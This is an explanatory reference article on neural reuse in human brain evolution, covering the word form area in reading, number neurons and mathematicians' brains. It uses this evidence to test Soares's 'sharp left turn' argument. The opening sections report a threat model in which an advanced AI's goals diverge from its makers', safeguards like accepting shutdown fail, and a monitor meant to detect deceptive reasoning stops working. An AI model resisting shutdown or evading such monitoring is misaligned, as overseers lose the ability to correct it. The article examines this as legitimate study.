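# Neural reuse in human brain evolution and the sharp left turn argument

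## The sharp left turn and the claim that old brain maps would stop working

Neural reuse is the use of an existing brain circuit for a new function, often while the circuit keeps its old one. The idea matters most for abilities that appeared late. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built brain tissue for it, and written mathematics is no older. Language is much older, but no other living primate has it. Yet humans do all three with a brain that has the same general plan as those of apes and monkeys, and much of the tissue involved previously served related functions. Neuroscientists still dispute how much of it did, and how closely related those functions were.

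The dispute bears on an argument in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some researchers in the field expect that a jump in an AI's abilities would leave its makers unable to understand its inner workings with the methods they used before, and they cite human evolution as an illustration. Nobody can yet inspect the AI systems they have in mind, but scientists can already study brains.

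### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, described the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*. (An aligned system pursues the goals its makers intended.) He guesses that some team's AI will at some point begin to generalize far outside its training, well enough to master physics or bioengineering without specific practice, and that its alignment will not generalize along with its capabilities. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, he argues, so training tends to lead systems toward good reasoning. Nothing comparably strong pulls a system's goals toward the ones its makers wanted. Safeguards that looked solid in training, such as a willingness to let operators shut the system down, would then fail because they obstruct the goals the system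 actually has.

Soares models the sharp left turn on apes becoming human. Natural selection optimized apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an animal's genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, but the apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Once humans could reason about fitness explicitly, they still did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms, which prevent conception. They also reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this the central analogy. He adds that the turn does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself into a better AI, because humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their own minds. Several writers reject the comparison between evolution and AI training, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews their replies.

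### The brain-imaging thought experiment

That post is mostly about goals. The claim about maps comes from Soares's July 2022 follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, which reviews other people's research proposals. One proposal is to train a second system alongside an AI to read out the AI's knowledge and raise the alarm as soon as the AI's reasoning starts to involve deception.

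Soares answers with a story about someone who images mammal brains throughout their evolution. The imager sees hunger instincts, notes that the animals are not yet clever enough to represent genetic fitness, and plans to correct their motives once they are. The imager has more or less decoded the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, and has a decent idea of what an animal is visualizing. This works as far as the primates. Then the lineage goes through its sharp left turn, developing an internal language and a stock of abstract concepts, and the imager finds the tools lacking for "abstract mathematical reasoning about topology". Soares expects the read-out system to fail in the same way, just when its warnings would matter most. If it kept working, he says, it would have to be capable enough to decode an alien mind, and its makers would then have to keep it honest through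 a sharp left turn of its own.

Soares presents this as something one could imagine and cites no neuroscience for it, but it includes the empirical claim that the leap to human thought reorganized cognition so much that earlier findings about the brain no longer helped. It isn't obvious how strong a claim he intends. A commenter on the post objected that scientists who want to understand human brains spend much of their time studying nonhuman ones. Another replied that they do this mostly for ethical reasons, and that Soares would probably not call a perfect understanding of the predecessor useless. On that reading, the leap poses a new problem and leaves little time to solve it. The claim therefore has a strong version, in which the old knowledge doesn't help, and a weak version, in which it helps but isn't enough. The weak version is much harder to refute because almost any gap in understanding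 counts in its favour.

Both versions are separate from the claim about goals, because humans would go on using contraception even if an observer had a perfect map of the human brain. Soares also separates the two claims when he discusses interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network represent and do. He thinks interpretability would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's architecture happened to make it easy to aim, and the tools gave a deep enough understanding to aim it. Evidence about old brain maps bears on the first condition but hardly at all on the other two.

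### What researchers can observe

Nobody has watched one lineage of brains evolve. Researchers compare living species, and they compare people before and after they learn something.

Researchers usually study human brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), inferring it from changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind. They typically subtract the signal during a control task from the signal during the task of interest. The smallest unit of the image is often a cube two or three millimetres across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. When two tasks activate the same spot, researchers cannot easily tell from an ordinary scan whether the tasks use the same neurons or separate, intermixed populations. Activity also does not show that a task depends on the spot; studies of patients with damage there are better evidence for that. In animals, researchers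 can record through electrodes in the brain. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, point to the limits of human imaging before turning to macaque monkeys to study a question about human reading.

A cortical area is a patch of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer sheet, that researchers distinguish from its neighbours by its cell structure, its connections or what it responds to. These criteria don't always give the same border. Applying a finding from macaques to humans requires a homologue, which is a structure in the other species inherited from the same structure in a common ancestor. A bird's wing is homologous to a human arm but not to a fly's wing, though both wings are used for flight. *Embodied Heuristics* uses the standard term "analogy" for the relation between the two wings. According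 to Rajalingham and colleagues, the macaque and human lineages separated about 25 million years ago, and decades of work support homologies between the two species' visual pathways. Because the macaque lineage has also been evolving since the split, macaques provide only an estimate of the ancestral brain, and the estimate is better where several related species agree.

### Reuse and its rivals

*Neural reuse*, a 2010 paper by the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, discusses four recent theories that share the claim that circuits formed for one purpose commonly acquire others, during evolution or normal development, and often keep the first. Anderson's own theory, the massive redeployment hypothesis, starts from the idea that evolution might often do better to reuse components than to build new ones. He draws three predictions from it. A typical brain region should support many functions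 in quite different kinds of task. Older regions should take part in more functions than younger ones, because they have been available for longer. Recently evolved functions should use more regions, more widely scattered, than old functions do, because there is little reason to expect the useful parts to be close together. If evolution had added a dedicated circuit for each ability, we would expect compact clusters, which need less wiring. Anderson reports that a survey of imaging studies supports all three predictions.

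The theory rests on a distinction between a region's working and its uses. The working is the low-level operation that the local circuit performs, and it stays more or less fixed. The uses are the many tasks to which that operation contributes. On this view, language and vision differ less in which regions take part than in how those regions combine. Anderson regards widespread reuse as settled, but acknowledges that he has no model of how one circuit can have several uses. His favourite comparison, component reuse in software, fails here because a running program makes separate copies of a component, while the brain has to use the actual circuit.

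Mental rotation, the ability to turn an object around in the imagination, is a proposed example of reuse in this sense. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021) suggest in *From Action to Cognition* that it arose from a recombination of resources for planning movements. Finding that the same circuit is active in mental rotation and movement planning in the same brain would support this, ideally along with evidence that damage to the circuit impairs both.

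Neuronal recycling is reuse within one lifetime, in which a cultural skill comes to use cortex suited to a related task. The term comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose standard example is learning to read. *A cultural side effect* quotes the condition he and Laurent Cohen set, that the skill needs circuits "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to give over part of their resources to it. Researchers identify recycling by comparing people with and without the skill, or the same people before and after lessons, and looking for tissue that served a related function before learning and responds differently afterward.

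A referee of *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, a paper on how people read graphs, wanted an example of a cultural invention that does not rest on recycling. The paper replies that there cannot be one, because every cultural invention goes beyond what evolution provided and so must encroach on brain areas that already had other functions. This makes it nearly true by definition that recycling occurs. But the hypothesis also predicts limits, and that prediction could prove false. Because the cortex is not equally suited to everything, people in different cultures should end up using much the same areas for the same skill, and in much the same way.

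Exaptation is the broader evolutionary term, introduced by Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba in the early 1980s. It covers any trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and was later put to another. *Adaptation and Exaptation* gives the examples of bird feathers, which descend from structures that regulated heat, and two small bones in the mammalian ear, which were jaw bones in reptiles. The ear bones no longer hinge a jaw, so exaptation as defined here does not require the old function to survive, though Ptak and colleagues use a narrower definition that does. Evidence for exaptation has to come from fossils or living relatives that show the trait existed before its present use.

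These three overlap. Reuse that comes about through evolution is exaptation of a circuit, and recycling is reuse over a shorter timescale. Duplication with divergence is an alternative to all of them, in which a gene or circuit is copied and the copy changes while the original keeps its function. Human colour vision is a familiar example. Most mammals have two cone pigments. *Uniform trichromacy in Alouatta caraya and Alouatta seniculus* describes how the gene for the long-wavelength pigment duplicated in the lineage of Old World monkeys, apes and humans, and later mutations left one version most sensitive to long wavelengths and the other to middle ones. Chakraborty and Jarvis (2015), in *Brain evolution by brain pathway duplication*, propose that whole brain pathways can duplicate and diverge in the same way, and they apply the idea to vocal learning and speech. A pair of similar structures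 where related species have only one suggests duplication, though *Sequence and hierarchy in vocal rhythms and phonology* rightly argues that one must first know the earlier state.

Replacement occurs when a new mechanism takes over an old one's work and the old one is lost. It can be recognized when the work continues after the old mechanism has gone. The pigments probably provide an example of this too. Early vertebrates had separate blue and ultraviolet pigments. According to *The vertebrate ancestral repertoire of visual opsins, transducin alpha subunits*, the ancestor of placental mammals lost the blue pigment, and living mammals see blue with the descendant of the ultraviolet one. This leaves open whether the takeover came before the loss. The ultraviolet pigment was itself exapted, so a single change can involve both exaptation and replacement.

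Of the five, replacement fits the strong version of Soares's story best. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the mammalian brain evolved by elaborating existing circuits and adding new ones, and that many ancient circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem remain essential. If that is right, replacement has little support as a general account of the brain. But the paper is a viewpoint article, mainly about attention and the control of movement. Also, an imager who could read all the old circuits might still be unable to read the new ones.

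### A test for old maps

Soares's story raises the question of whether an old map of a brain circuit would still help, which is different from whether evolution reused the circuit. The test for every case in this reference is therefore whether a brain map made before the change would still have been useful after it. This test is the reference's own, and neither Soares nor Anderson proposes it. It has three parts because a brain map can record location (where a function sits), code (the format in which the tissue represents things) and content (what it represents).

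Suppose a species of monkey has a patch of cortex whose neurons fire faster the farther away a fruit is. Researchers map the patch, noting the rule that faster firing means a larger amount and the subject matter, distance to fruit. They build a decoder, a program that turns the patch's firing rates into metres. Much later, the monkeys' descendants have begun to trade, and a new team connects the old decoder to the patch.

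The patch might now handle prices as well, with faster firing for higher ones. The decoder's output would then indicate that cheap nuts are close by and expensive nuts are far away. The map would still be correct about location and code but wrong about content, though the errors would be orderly enough that a patient team might work out what had happened. Alternatively, the patch might still handle distance, but with each neuron firing only for one particular distance. The map would then be wrong about the code, and the decoder would produce nonsense even though the location and content were still correct. Or the same neural code for distance may now operate in a different part of the brain, in which case the decoder would work perfectly once somebody found the right place to attach it.

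Anderson's theory predicts something like the price case. If a brain area's workings stay fixed while its uses multiply, a map of the workings remains useful even as a list of uses goes out of date. Anderson also complains that vision researchers tend to assign visual functions to an area while memory researchers assign memory functions, so the label captures at best one of the area's uses. An old map might therefore fail after a leap because it was already incomplete. Recycling should have similar effects on the map, with some disturbance of the old function. After a duplication, the map would still be right about the original and would offer a first guess about the copy. Replacement puts all three parts at risk.

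To be useful in this sense, a map must help a researcher understand the changed brain faster or better than they could without it. Soares has a higher standard in mind. A monitor meant to catch an AI contemplating deception has to read what the AI is contemplating, so content matters most for his purposes, and knowing where to look is only a start. If a map were still right about location but no longer about content, that would be evidence against the strong version of his claim but not the weak one.

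## How reading recruits part of the visual cortex

Reading is too recent for natural selection to have built a brain area for it, yet literate adults have a small patch of cortex that responds more strongly to written words than to other kinds of picture. This patch, called the visual word form area, is on the underside of the left hemisphere, toward the back. It is in nearly the same place in all good readers, whatever writing system they use. Reading also seems to depend on it. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes a patient with epilepsy who lost the ability to read after surgeons removed the tissue at this site. Other patients with damage at or near it read slowly, one letter at a time.

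The word area is in the ventral visual cortex, the part of the visual system that recognizes things by their appearance. This cortex contains patches that respond most to particular categories, arranged in much the same order in everyone. Place patches lie nearest the midline, face patches lie farther out, and the word area lies just beyond the face patches.

### The recycling hypothesis

Dehaene and Cohen (2007), in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, explain the word area as neuronal recycling, so the tissue must have been close to what reading needs before anyone learned to read. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, lists the properties that make the tissue suitable: it favours the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest, it recognizes a shape despite changes in its appearance, and it has fairly direct fibres to the language areas.

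The location of the word area may depend most on its connections. The area is in the same place in people who are blind, and *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex* (Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues, 2015) concludes that visual constraints cannot explain this and suggests a bias in connectivity instead. The preference for central vision is also less fixed at the outset than it once seemed. *Development differentially sculpts receptive fields across early and high-level human visual cortex* reports that this preference continues to grow in word and face regions between childhood and adulthood, so reading cannot simply build on a fully developed preference.

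If reading recycles older tissue, other primates should have visual cortex that can already tell letter strings apart. The tissue's older properties should also interfere with reading wherever they don't suit it. For example, the visual system initially treats left-right mirror images as the same thing (mirror invariance), which helps with recognizing a cup but makes b and d easy to confuse. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* suggests that literacy may affect only the visual properties that interfere with reading in this way.

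The most disputed prediction is that cortex recruited to recognize written words may become worse at its earlier functions. Most of the experiments since 2007 have looked for signs of this.

### Adults who never learned to read

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school as children but learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school. Eleven of the schooled readers matched the illiterate group in socioeconomic status. This design separated the effects of reading from those of schooling, which most earlier studies had confounded. The participants looked at letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards while watching for a star, an easy task that kept their attention on the screen.

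The faster people read, the more strongly the word area responded to letter strings. Reading performance accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in this response between individuals. People who learned to read as adults also showed the increase, so it doesn't depend on learning in childhood.

The same site also responded to other pictures, particularly faces and tools. Its response to faces was clearly weaker in the schooled readers than in illiterate adults of the same social background (p = 0.003), although the decline across all 63 participants was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Reading ability made no difference to the response at the spot near the word area where each person responded most to faces. The response to faces fell only in rings of cortex some distance from that spot. This reduction was smaller in people who had learned to read as adults than in people who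 had gone to school.

Other changes looked like gains. In better readers, the visual cortex at the back of the brain responded more strongly to nearly everything they were shown. Their primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, responded more to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, as one might expect after years of reading lines of text. In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found stronger coupling between early visual cortex and structures beneath the cortex after illiterate Hindi speakers learned to read.

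A comparison between groups of adults can't show how a difference arose. Readers might respond less to faces at this site because the response to words displaced the response to faces, or because the response to faces never spread there. Averaging over people whose brain areas lie in slightly different places can also make neighbouring responses appear to overlap. To avoid both problems, researchers had to follow the same people as they learned to read.

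### Children before and after their first lessons

Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, followed ten French six-year-olds. They scanned each child six times, roughly every two months from the end of kindergarten through the first year of school, and scanned eight again a year later. The children could read at most seven words a minute at the first scan and averaged 33 by the end of the first school year. In the scanner, the children watched for the cartoon character Waldo among words, numbers, faces, houses, tools and bodies with the heads cropped off.

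Before the children started school, the researchers found no part of their visual cortex that responded more to words than to other images. Two to four months into the school year, a word area had appeared at its adult location, and it stayed there. The response was clear in eight of the ten children and weak in the other two.

The researchers then checked the early scans to see what the same voxels, the small cubes that make up an fMRI image, had responded to before the children could read. The voxels had responded somewhat to tools (0.51 on the study's scale of activation), less to bodies (0.32) and hardly at all to faces (0.09). The preference for tools barely distinguished them from the rest of the ventral visual cortex. It persisted after the children learned to read, and tools still produced the same pattern of activity within the word area. The patches for faces, houses, tools and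 bodies did not shrink or move.

Dehaene-Lambertz and her colleagues revised the recycling hypothesis to fit the evidence. In their model, the ventral visual cortex of a six-year-old is a mosaic in which some columns of neurons already specialize in faces, houses or tools and others are still uncommitted. Learning to read makes some of the uncommitted columns specialize in words. In people who never learn to read, responses to faces and tools gradually spread into those columns instead. This would explain why illiterate adults respond more strongly to faces without assuming that readers lose any existing response to them, because reading would only prevent that response from growing.

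A sample of ten children could easily miss a modest decline. An adult learner showed the same rise in the word response, though more slowly. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes how Braga and colleagues followed one illiterate adult who was learning to read. At first the person's word area responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards, but its response to words then rose steadily as the person's reading improved.

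### Whether words displace faces or limbs

The French children saw pictures of whole bodies but not of separate limbs. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) summarizes a 2021 longitudinal study of children by Nordt and colleagues that did include limbs. Word-selective cortex in the left hemisphere emerged partly from voxels that had weakly preferred limbs and partly from voxels with no clear preference. The preference for limbs faded as the children grew. This is closer to displacement than anything in the French data.

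It isn't certain that words caused the fading, though. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* finds a similar decline on the side of the temporal lobe, outside the ventral cortex that contains the word area. It also notes that children look more at hands when they view everyday scenes, while adults look more at text. This change in what people look at could shrink limb regions in both hemispheres without any competition for space. It would not readily explain why the shrinkage is greater on the left, and the paper still favours recycling from limbs to words in the ventral cortex. The decline is also hard to interpret because a voxel counts as limb-selective if it responds more to limbs than to other things, so it can lose that label when its response to something else grows.

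The case that reading displaces the brain's response to faces has become weaker. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, from completely illiterate to highly literate. Literacy did not reduce the extent of the response to other pictures. Text and faces produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers, which is hard to explain if words had displaced faces. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, describes the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours (*Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics).

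Training studies support the same conclusion. *The effect of literacy acquisition on cortical and subcortical networks* followed 25 adults in villages near Lucknow, India, through a course in reading and writing. Their brain responses to text grew, but the study found no direct evidence of an effect on responses to faces, tools, houses or checkerboards. This result also counts against the idea that literacy improves vision in general. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes a randomized trial in which five-year-olds received lessons in either reading or spoken language. Magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, showed that the two kinds of lesson changed the children's visual responses in different ways, with no clear tradeoff between responses to words and to other categories.

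The remaining evidence for an effect on faces is a shift toward the right hemisphere. In the French children, the right hemisphere's response to faces rose with reading speed. Dehaene-Lambertz and her colleagues take this to mean that words block the growth of the face area on the left, and they cite a similar pattern in the adults in the 2010 study. But the adult pattern is poor support, because it was absent when Dehaene and colleagues compared illiterate adults with matched readers, and it distinguished city dwellers from country dwellers better than readers from non-readers. Dehaene's team suggested that familiarity was responsible.

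Learning to read most likely does not displace the cortex's existing responses to faces, though it may limit how far those responses later spread. Whether it displaces responses to limbs is still unclear. The French study ended when the children were about eight, and limb regions keep shrinking long after that, so word responses may at first share cortex with an older function and compete with it only later.

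### Letter strings in the monkey brain

A word area appears within months of starting school, so the tissue must already be good at something close to recognizing words. Rajalingham and colleagues looked for this ability in four macaques that had never been trained with letters. They recorded from 510 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the monkey's ventral visual pathway, and from 277 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of its input. The monkeys only had to look at 308 four-letter English words and 308 four-letter non-words. The researchers then trained a decoder that takes a weighted sum of the activity at all the sites, and tested it on strings not used in training.

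The decoder sorted 76 percent of the strings correctly with the inferior temporal recordings and 57 percent with the V4 recordings, where guessing would give 50 percent. Six baboons that another team had trained on the same task had a median score of 72 percent, and the inferior temporal decoder tended to make errors on the same kinds of string as the baboons.

The monkeys had nothing resembling a word area. No single site strongly preferred words or non-words, and the 10% of sites with a weak preference did not cluster together. The information that distinguished words from non-words was spread across the whole population of sites, so the decoder had to combine signals from many of them.

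This result is limited because a "word" in this task is only a string whose letter combinations are typical of English, regardless of meaning. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes four pigeons that were given the same training as the baboons. They learned 26 to 58 words, compared with 81 to 308 for the baboons, but did about as well on words they had never seen. The task therefore doesn't require abilities unique to primates. The result still matters for the recycling hypothesis, which requires only that the tissue represent letter strings well enough for further learning to use.

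Monkeys can also develop specialized patches if they start learning young. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues cite experiments in which juvenile monkeys learned to recognize letters, cartoon faces and Tetris-like shapes. The monkeys developed a separate patch for each category, in the same place from one animal to the next.

### New function or stronger old one

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that brain tissue takes on new functions in many of the textbook cases. They re-examine classic studies of blindness, deafness, amputation and stroke, and argue that the apparent takeovers mostly strengthen capacities the tissue already had. They attribute part of the confusion to how researchers derive cortical maps. If a map labels each spot by whatever excites it most, a small change in the relative strength of its responses can flip the label, and the spot then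 appears to have been taken over even though its old response is still there. Earlier, Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, showed that phantom pain in amputees was independent of cortical remapping, contrary to the theory that a mismatch between the brain's old and new organization causes the pain.

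The criticism fits the reading data well, even though learning to read involves no injury or sensory loss. A map of each voxel's preferred category would have shown some of the French children's voxels changing from tools to words, even though their response to tools stayed the same. The macaque recordings suggest that visual cortex can tell letter strings apart before any training to do so.

Supporters of recycling can accept most of this, since the hypothesis always required tissue whose existing function was close to the one needed. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* postulates that an area keeps its functional goal when it acquires a new specialization, much as Anderson's theory holds that a region keeps working the same way as its uses multiply. Blind people's word areas are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain, because visual cortex there seems to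 handle symbols that never came through the eyes. Even that may be an old capacity if, as Hannagan and colleagues propose, the area's connections suited it to symbols from the start. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new function. Researchers cannot detect a response to words in the area before children start school, yet a year later that response dominates it, which is a large change even if the machinery behind it is old.

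### What survives of a map made before school

If researchers mapped a child's ventral visual cortex before the first reading lesson, most of the map would still be correct two years later, including the patches for faces, houses, tools and bodies. The position of the word area would have been harder to predict. The researchers could have ruled out cortex that strongly preferred another category, because those voxels responded less than average to words from the beginning. In the remaining cortex, responses to pictures gave almost no indication of which voxels would come to prefer words. The area's connections, or its response to print, might have been better predictors. According to *Neural processing of vision and language in kindergarten*, the response to print before reading instruction predicts how well children read at the end of second grade. However, some children already know a few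 letters before instruction, so the change may have begun by the time their response is measured.

The word area's pattern for tools also remained stable from each scan to the next, so a decoder trained on that pattern before the children started school would probably still have recognized tools afterward. But scans at this resolution cannot show whether tools and words share neurons there. If they don't, knowing how the area encodes tools may help little in understanding how it encodes words.

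The macaque recordings give some reason for optimism here. For the typical letter or word task, Rajalingham and colleagues needed only 48 examples to train a new decoder on the existing activity. Knowing the old code would even have helped predict a common mistake. Decoders trained on the monkeys' activity were slightly prone to confuse letters that are roughly left-right mirror images, and children learning to read make the same kind of error.

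A map of the cortex made before reading would be least useful for predicting what the future word area would come to respond to. An accurate entry would have recorded a weak response to pictures, slightly stronger for tools, and would have omitted written words, which later became the area's main subject. Nothing in the entry would have suggested a response to sound either. When Dehaene and colleagues asked people to decide whether a spoken item was a real word, the area became active in those who could read but not in the illiterate group.

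A map of the language network would have remained more useful after a person learned to read. In people who could read, written sentences activated nearly all the left-hemisphere areas that spoken sentences activated in every group, including illiterate adults. Researchers who had located those areas in an illiterate adult would therefore know where to look for the meaning of a text once that person could read. They would still have to check whether a decoder trained on speech worked for print.

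## Mathematics and abstract concepts in number and navigation circuits

Mathematics, like reading, depends on learned symbols, but animals were judging quantities long before those symbols existed. They do so to choose between food sources and to decide whether to fight a rival group or retreat. If human mathematics grew out of the circuits for judging quantity, a map of those circuits in a monkey might still be useful for studying a mathematician's brain. Neuroscientists have similarly proposed that the circuits animals use to navigate may also organize concepts unrelated to place.

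### Number neurons in monkeys and crows

A number neuron fires most for one quantity. To find such neurons, researchers train a monkey to look at a set of dots, remember how many there were, and respond only if the next picture shows the same number. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* shows a neuron in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that fired most for six dots when researchers tested it with numbers from 1 to 30. It did so both while the dots were on the screen and while the monkey was remembering them. Some prefrontal neurons fire most for the same number whether the monkey sees dots or hears pulses of sound, so they can't be responding to how the items look.

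These neurons represent number only approximately. One that responds most strongly to six also responds to five and seven, and neurons tuned to larger numbers respond to a wider range of them. Animals likewise confuse neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones, and large numbers more often than small ones. This pattern follows the Weber–Fechner law, under which the ratio between two amounts matters more than the difference in telling them apart. Telling 20 from 10 is about as easy as telling 10 from 5, and much easier than telling 25 from 20.

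*Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) describes parietal neurons that represent number in another way. Their firing changed steadily with the number of dots, from 2 to 32, without peaking at any one value. The paper suggests that these neurons may supply input to the ones tuned to particular numbers. As in the example of the monkeys and the fruit, a decoder built for one kind would misread the other.

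The monkey number code also covers intended actions. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, trained two macaques to make as many hand movements as a numerical cue indicated. Neurons in a parietal area already known to represent the number of visible items also represented the number of movements the monkey intended to make. The output of a decoder applied to these neurons reflected the monkeys' tendency to make too many or too few movements. Number neurons can also become linked to symbols. Diester and Nieder (2007), in *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, taught two macaques to match Arabic numerals with numbers of dots. Afterward, some prefrontal neurons responded to a numeral much as they did to the matching number of dots.

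Andreas Nieder's group at the University of Tübingen also found number neurons in crows. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that number neurons in crows, monkeys and humans all follow the Weber–Fechner law. In another experiment, reported in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, crows had to perform between one and five actions, and 80 of the 339 recorded neurons were selective for the number of actions the crow was about to perform. Crows lack the six-layered cortex that contains the monkey's number neurons. According to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, birds and mammals have been evolving separately for more than 320 million years, and the crow neurons are in an area that may be the bird's equivalent of the prefrontal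 cortex.

The crow findings weaken any argument that similar codes imply common ancestry. Crows and monkeys seem to have evolved much the same code separately, in very different tissue, perhaps because it is a good way to represent quantity. Someone using a map of the monkey brain could have predicted the code in crows, but the map would have been a poor guide to its location. The case that humans inherited their number circuits from an ancestor shared with monkeys is stronger, because the locations also match. In both humans and monkeys, number tasks involve the prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, toward the top and back of the brain. The direct recordings from humans add less support because they come from the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain.

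It is also unclear how far judgments of number depend on the parietal neurons specifically. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes experiments in which researchers inactivated one of two parietal areas in monkeys. The monkeys became worse at number tasks, but also at telling colours apart. The areas may therefore contribute something more general, such as attention or decision-making.

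### Professional mathematicians

Noam Chomsky has described mathematics as an abstraction from the operations of language. Many mathematicians disagree, as did Einstein, who said words seemed to play no part in his thinking. To decide between these views, Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated controls (*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, 2016). The controls worked in subjects such as literature, history and philosophy, and had taken no mathematics courses since high school.

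Participants listened to each statement and then had four seconds to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless. There were 72 mathematical statements, divided equally among algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and 18 statements of general knowledge. The mathematical statements included "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and the general ones included a statement about what happened to debtors in ancient Greece. The mathematicians did about equally well on both kinds, with 63 percent correct on mathematics and 65 percent on general knowledge. The controls scored 64 percent on general knowledge but only 37 percent on mathematics, where guessing would give 33 percent.

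While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulcus, the inferior temporal cortex and several parts of the prefrontal cortex, and stayed high for about 15 seconds. The general knowledge statements did not activate these areas. In the controls, mathematics activated different areas. These overlapped with the areas that responded to meaningless general knowledge statements, apparently because the controls could not understand the mathematics.

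All four fields of mathematics activated the same areas, with only a little extra activity for geometry, even though one might expect geometry and topology to rely on spatial skills and algebra on something closer to grammar. The four fields included topology, which Soares chose as an example of what his imager couldn't read.

In separate scans, the participants did simple subtractions such as 7 − 2 and looked at numerals, formulas, faces and other pictures. Subtraction and the sight of numerals activated parts of the intraparietal sulcus and inferior temporal cortex in both groups. In the mathematicians, all of these parts also responded to advanced mathematics. Numbers in the advanced statements don't explain this overlap, because the researchers had avoided mentioning numbers directly, and the result hardly changed when they also removed statements with indirect references, such as "unit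 sphere".

Averaging across people can create a false overlap, so Amalric and Dehaene also analysed each person separately, using voxels 1.5 millimetres across. The voxels active during arithmetic also responded when the same person thought about advanced mathematics. They also compared patterns of activity across many voxels. In the intraparietal and inferior temporal areas, the pattern for advanced mathematics was more like the one for arithmetic than the one for ordinary sentences.

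The language areas became active while people listened to the statements, but mathematical statements activated them no more than general-knowledge statements did, and often less. The averaged images showed a very small overlap between mathematics and sentence processing in the left frontal lobe, but it was not significant in the more precise analysis of individuals. This is good evidence against a linguistic basis for mathematics, but only in experts. Amalric and Dehaene acknowledge that children might still need the language areas to learn mathematical concepts.

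Mathematical training may also have changed the visual cortex. Compared with the controls, the mathematicians had a larger area of inferior temporal cortex that responded to written formulas, and a spot on the right that responded less to faces. Amalric and Dehaene advise caution about the face result, which resembles the one from Dehaene's study of literate and illiterate adults and has the same weakness.

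### Whether the areas respond to mathematics or to difficulty

Effort seems unlikely to explain the activity in the mathematicians' network, since the easiest mathematical statements produced more activity than the hardest general knowledge statements. Effort was a possible explanation because much of the network coincides with the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active in almost any difficult task.

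Amalric and Dehaene tested the idea further with 14 mathematicians in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain* (2019). Some of the test statements were formulas that mathematicians know by heart, such as the expansion of (a + b)². The mathematicians judged these formulas in 0.88 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 seconds for facts about subjects such as music and film, but the formulas still activated the mathematical areas. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus did not track response time or accuracy. Logical words such as "not" in ordinary sentences were not enough to activate the mathematical areas.

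The network used for mathematics also responds to patterns in sound. In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (2023), Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues played people sequences of 16 tones made from two sounds. Some sequences had a simple structure, such as repeated pairs, and others had patterns nested within patterns. The areas that responded more as the structure became more complex overlapped extensively with the areas for calculation, and much less with those for language. Following such a sequence involves counting repetitions, so it has something in common with arithmetic, but "mathematics" would still be too narrow a label for these areas. Anderson makes the same criticism of brain maps in general.

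### Blind mathematicians

The network might have grown out of visual experience, since the inferior temporal areas are next to the visual pathway and many mathematicians say that they think in images. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, repeated the experiment with three blind mathematicians. One was born without eyes, and the other two had lost their sight by the ages of 10 and 11. These two scored 67 and 79 percent on the mathematical statements, at least as well as the sighted mathematicians. The one born without eyes, a research engineer with a doctorate in computer science, scored 44 percent.

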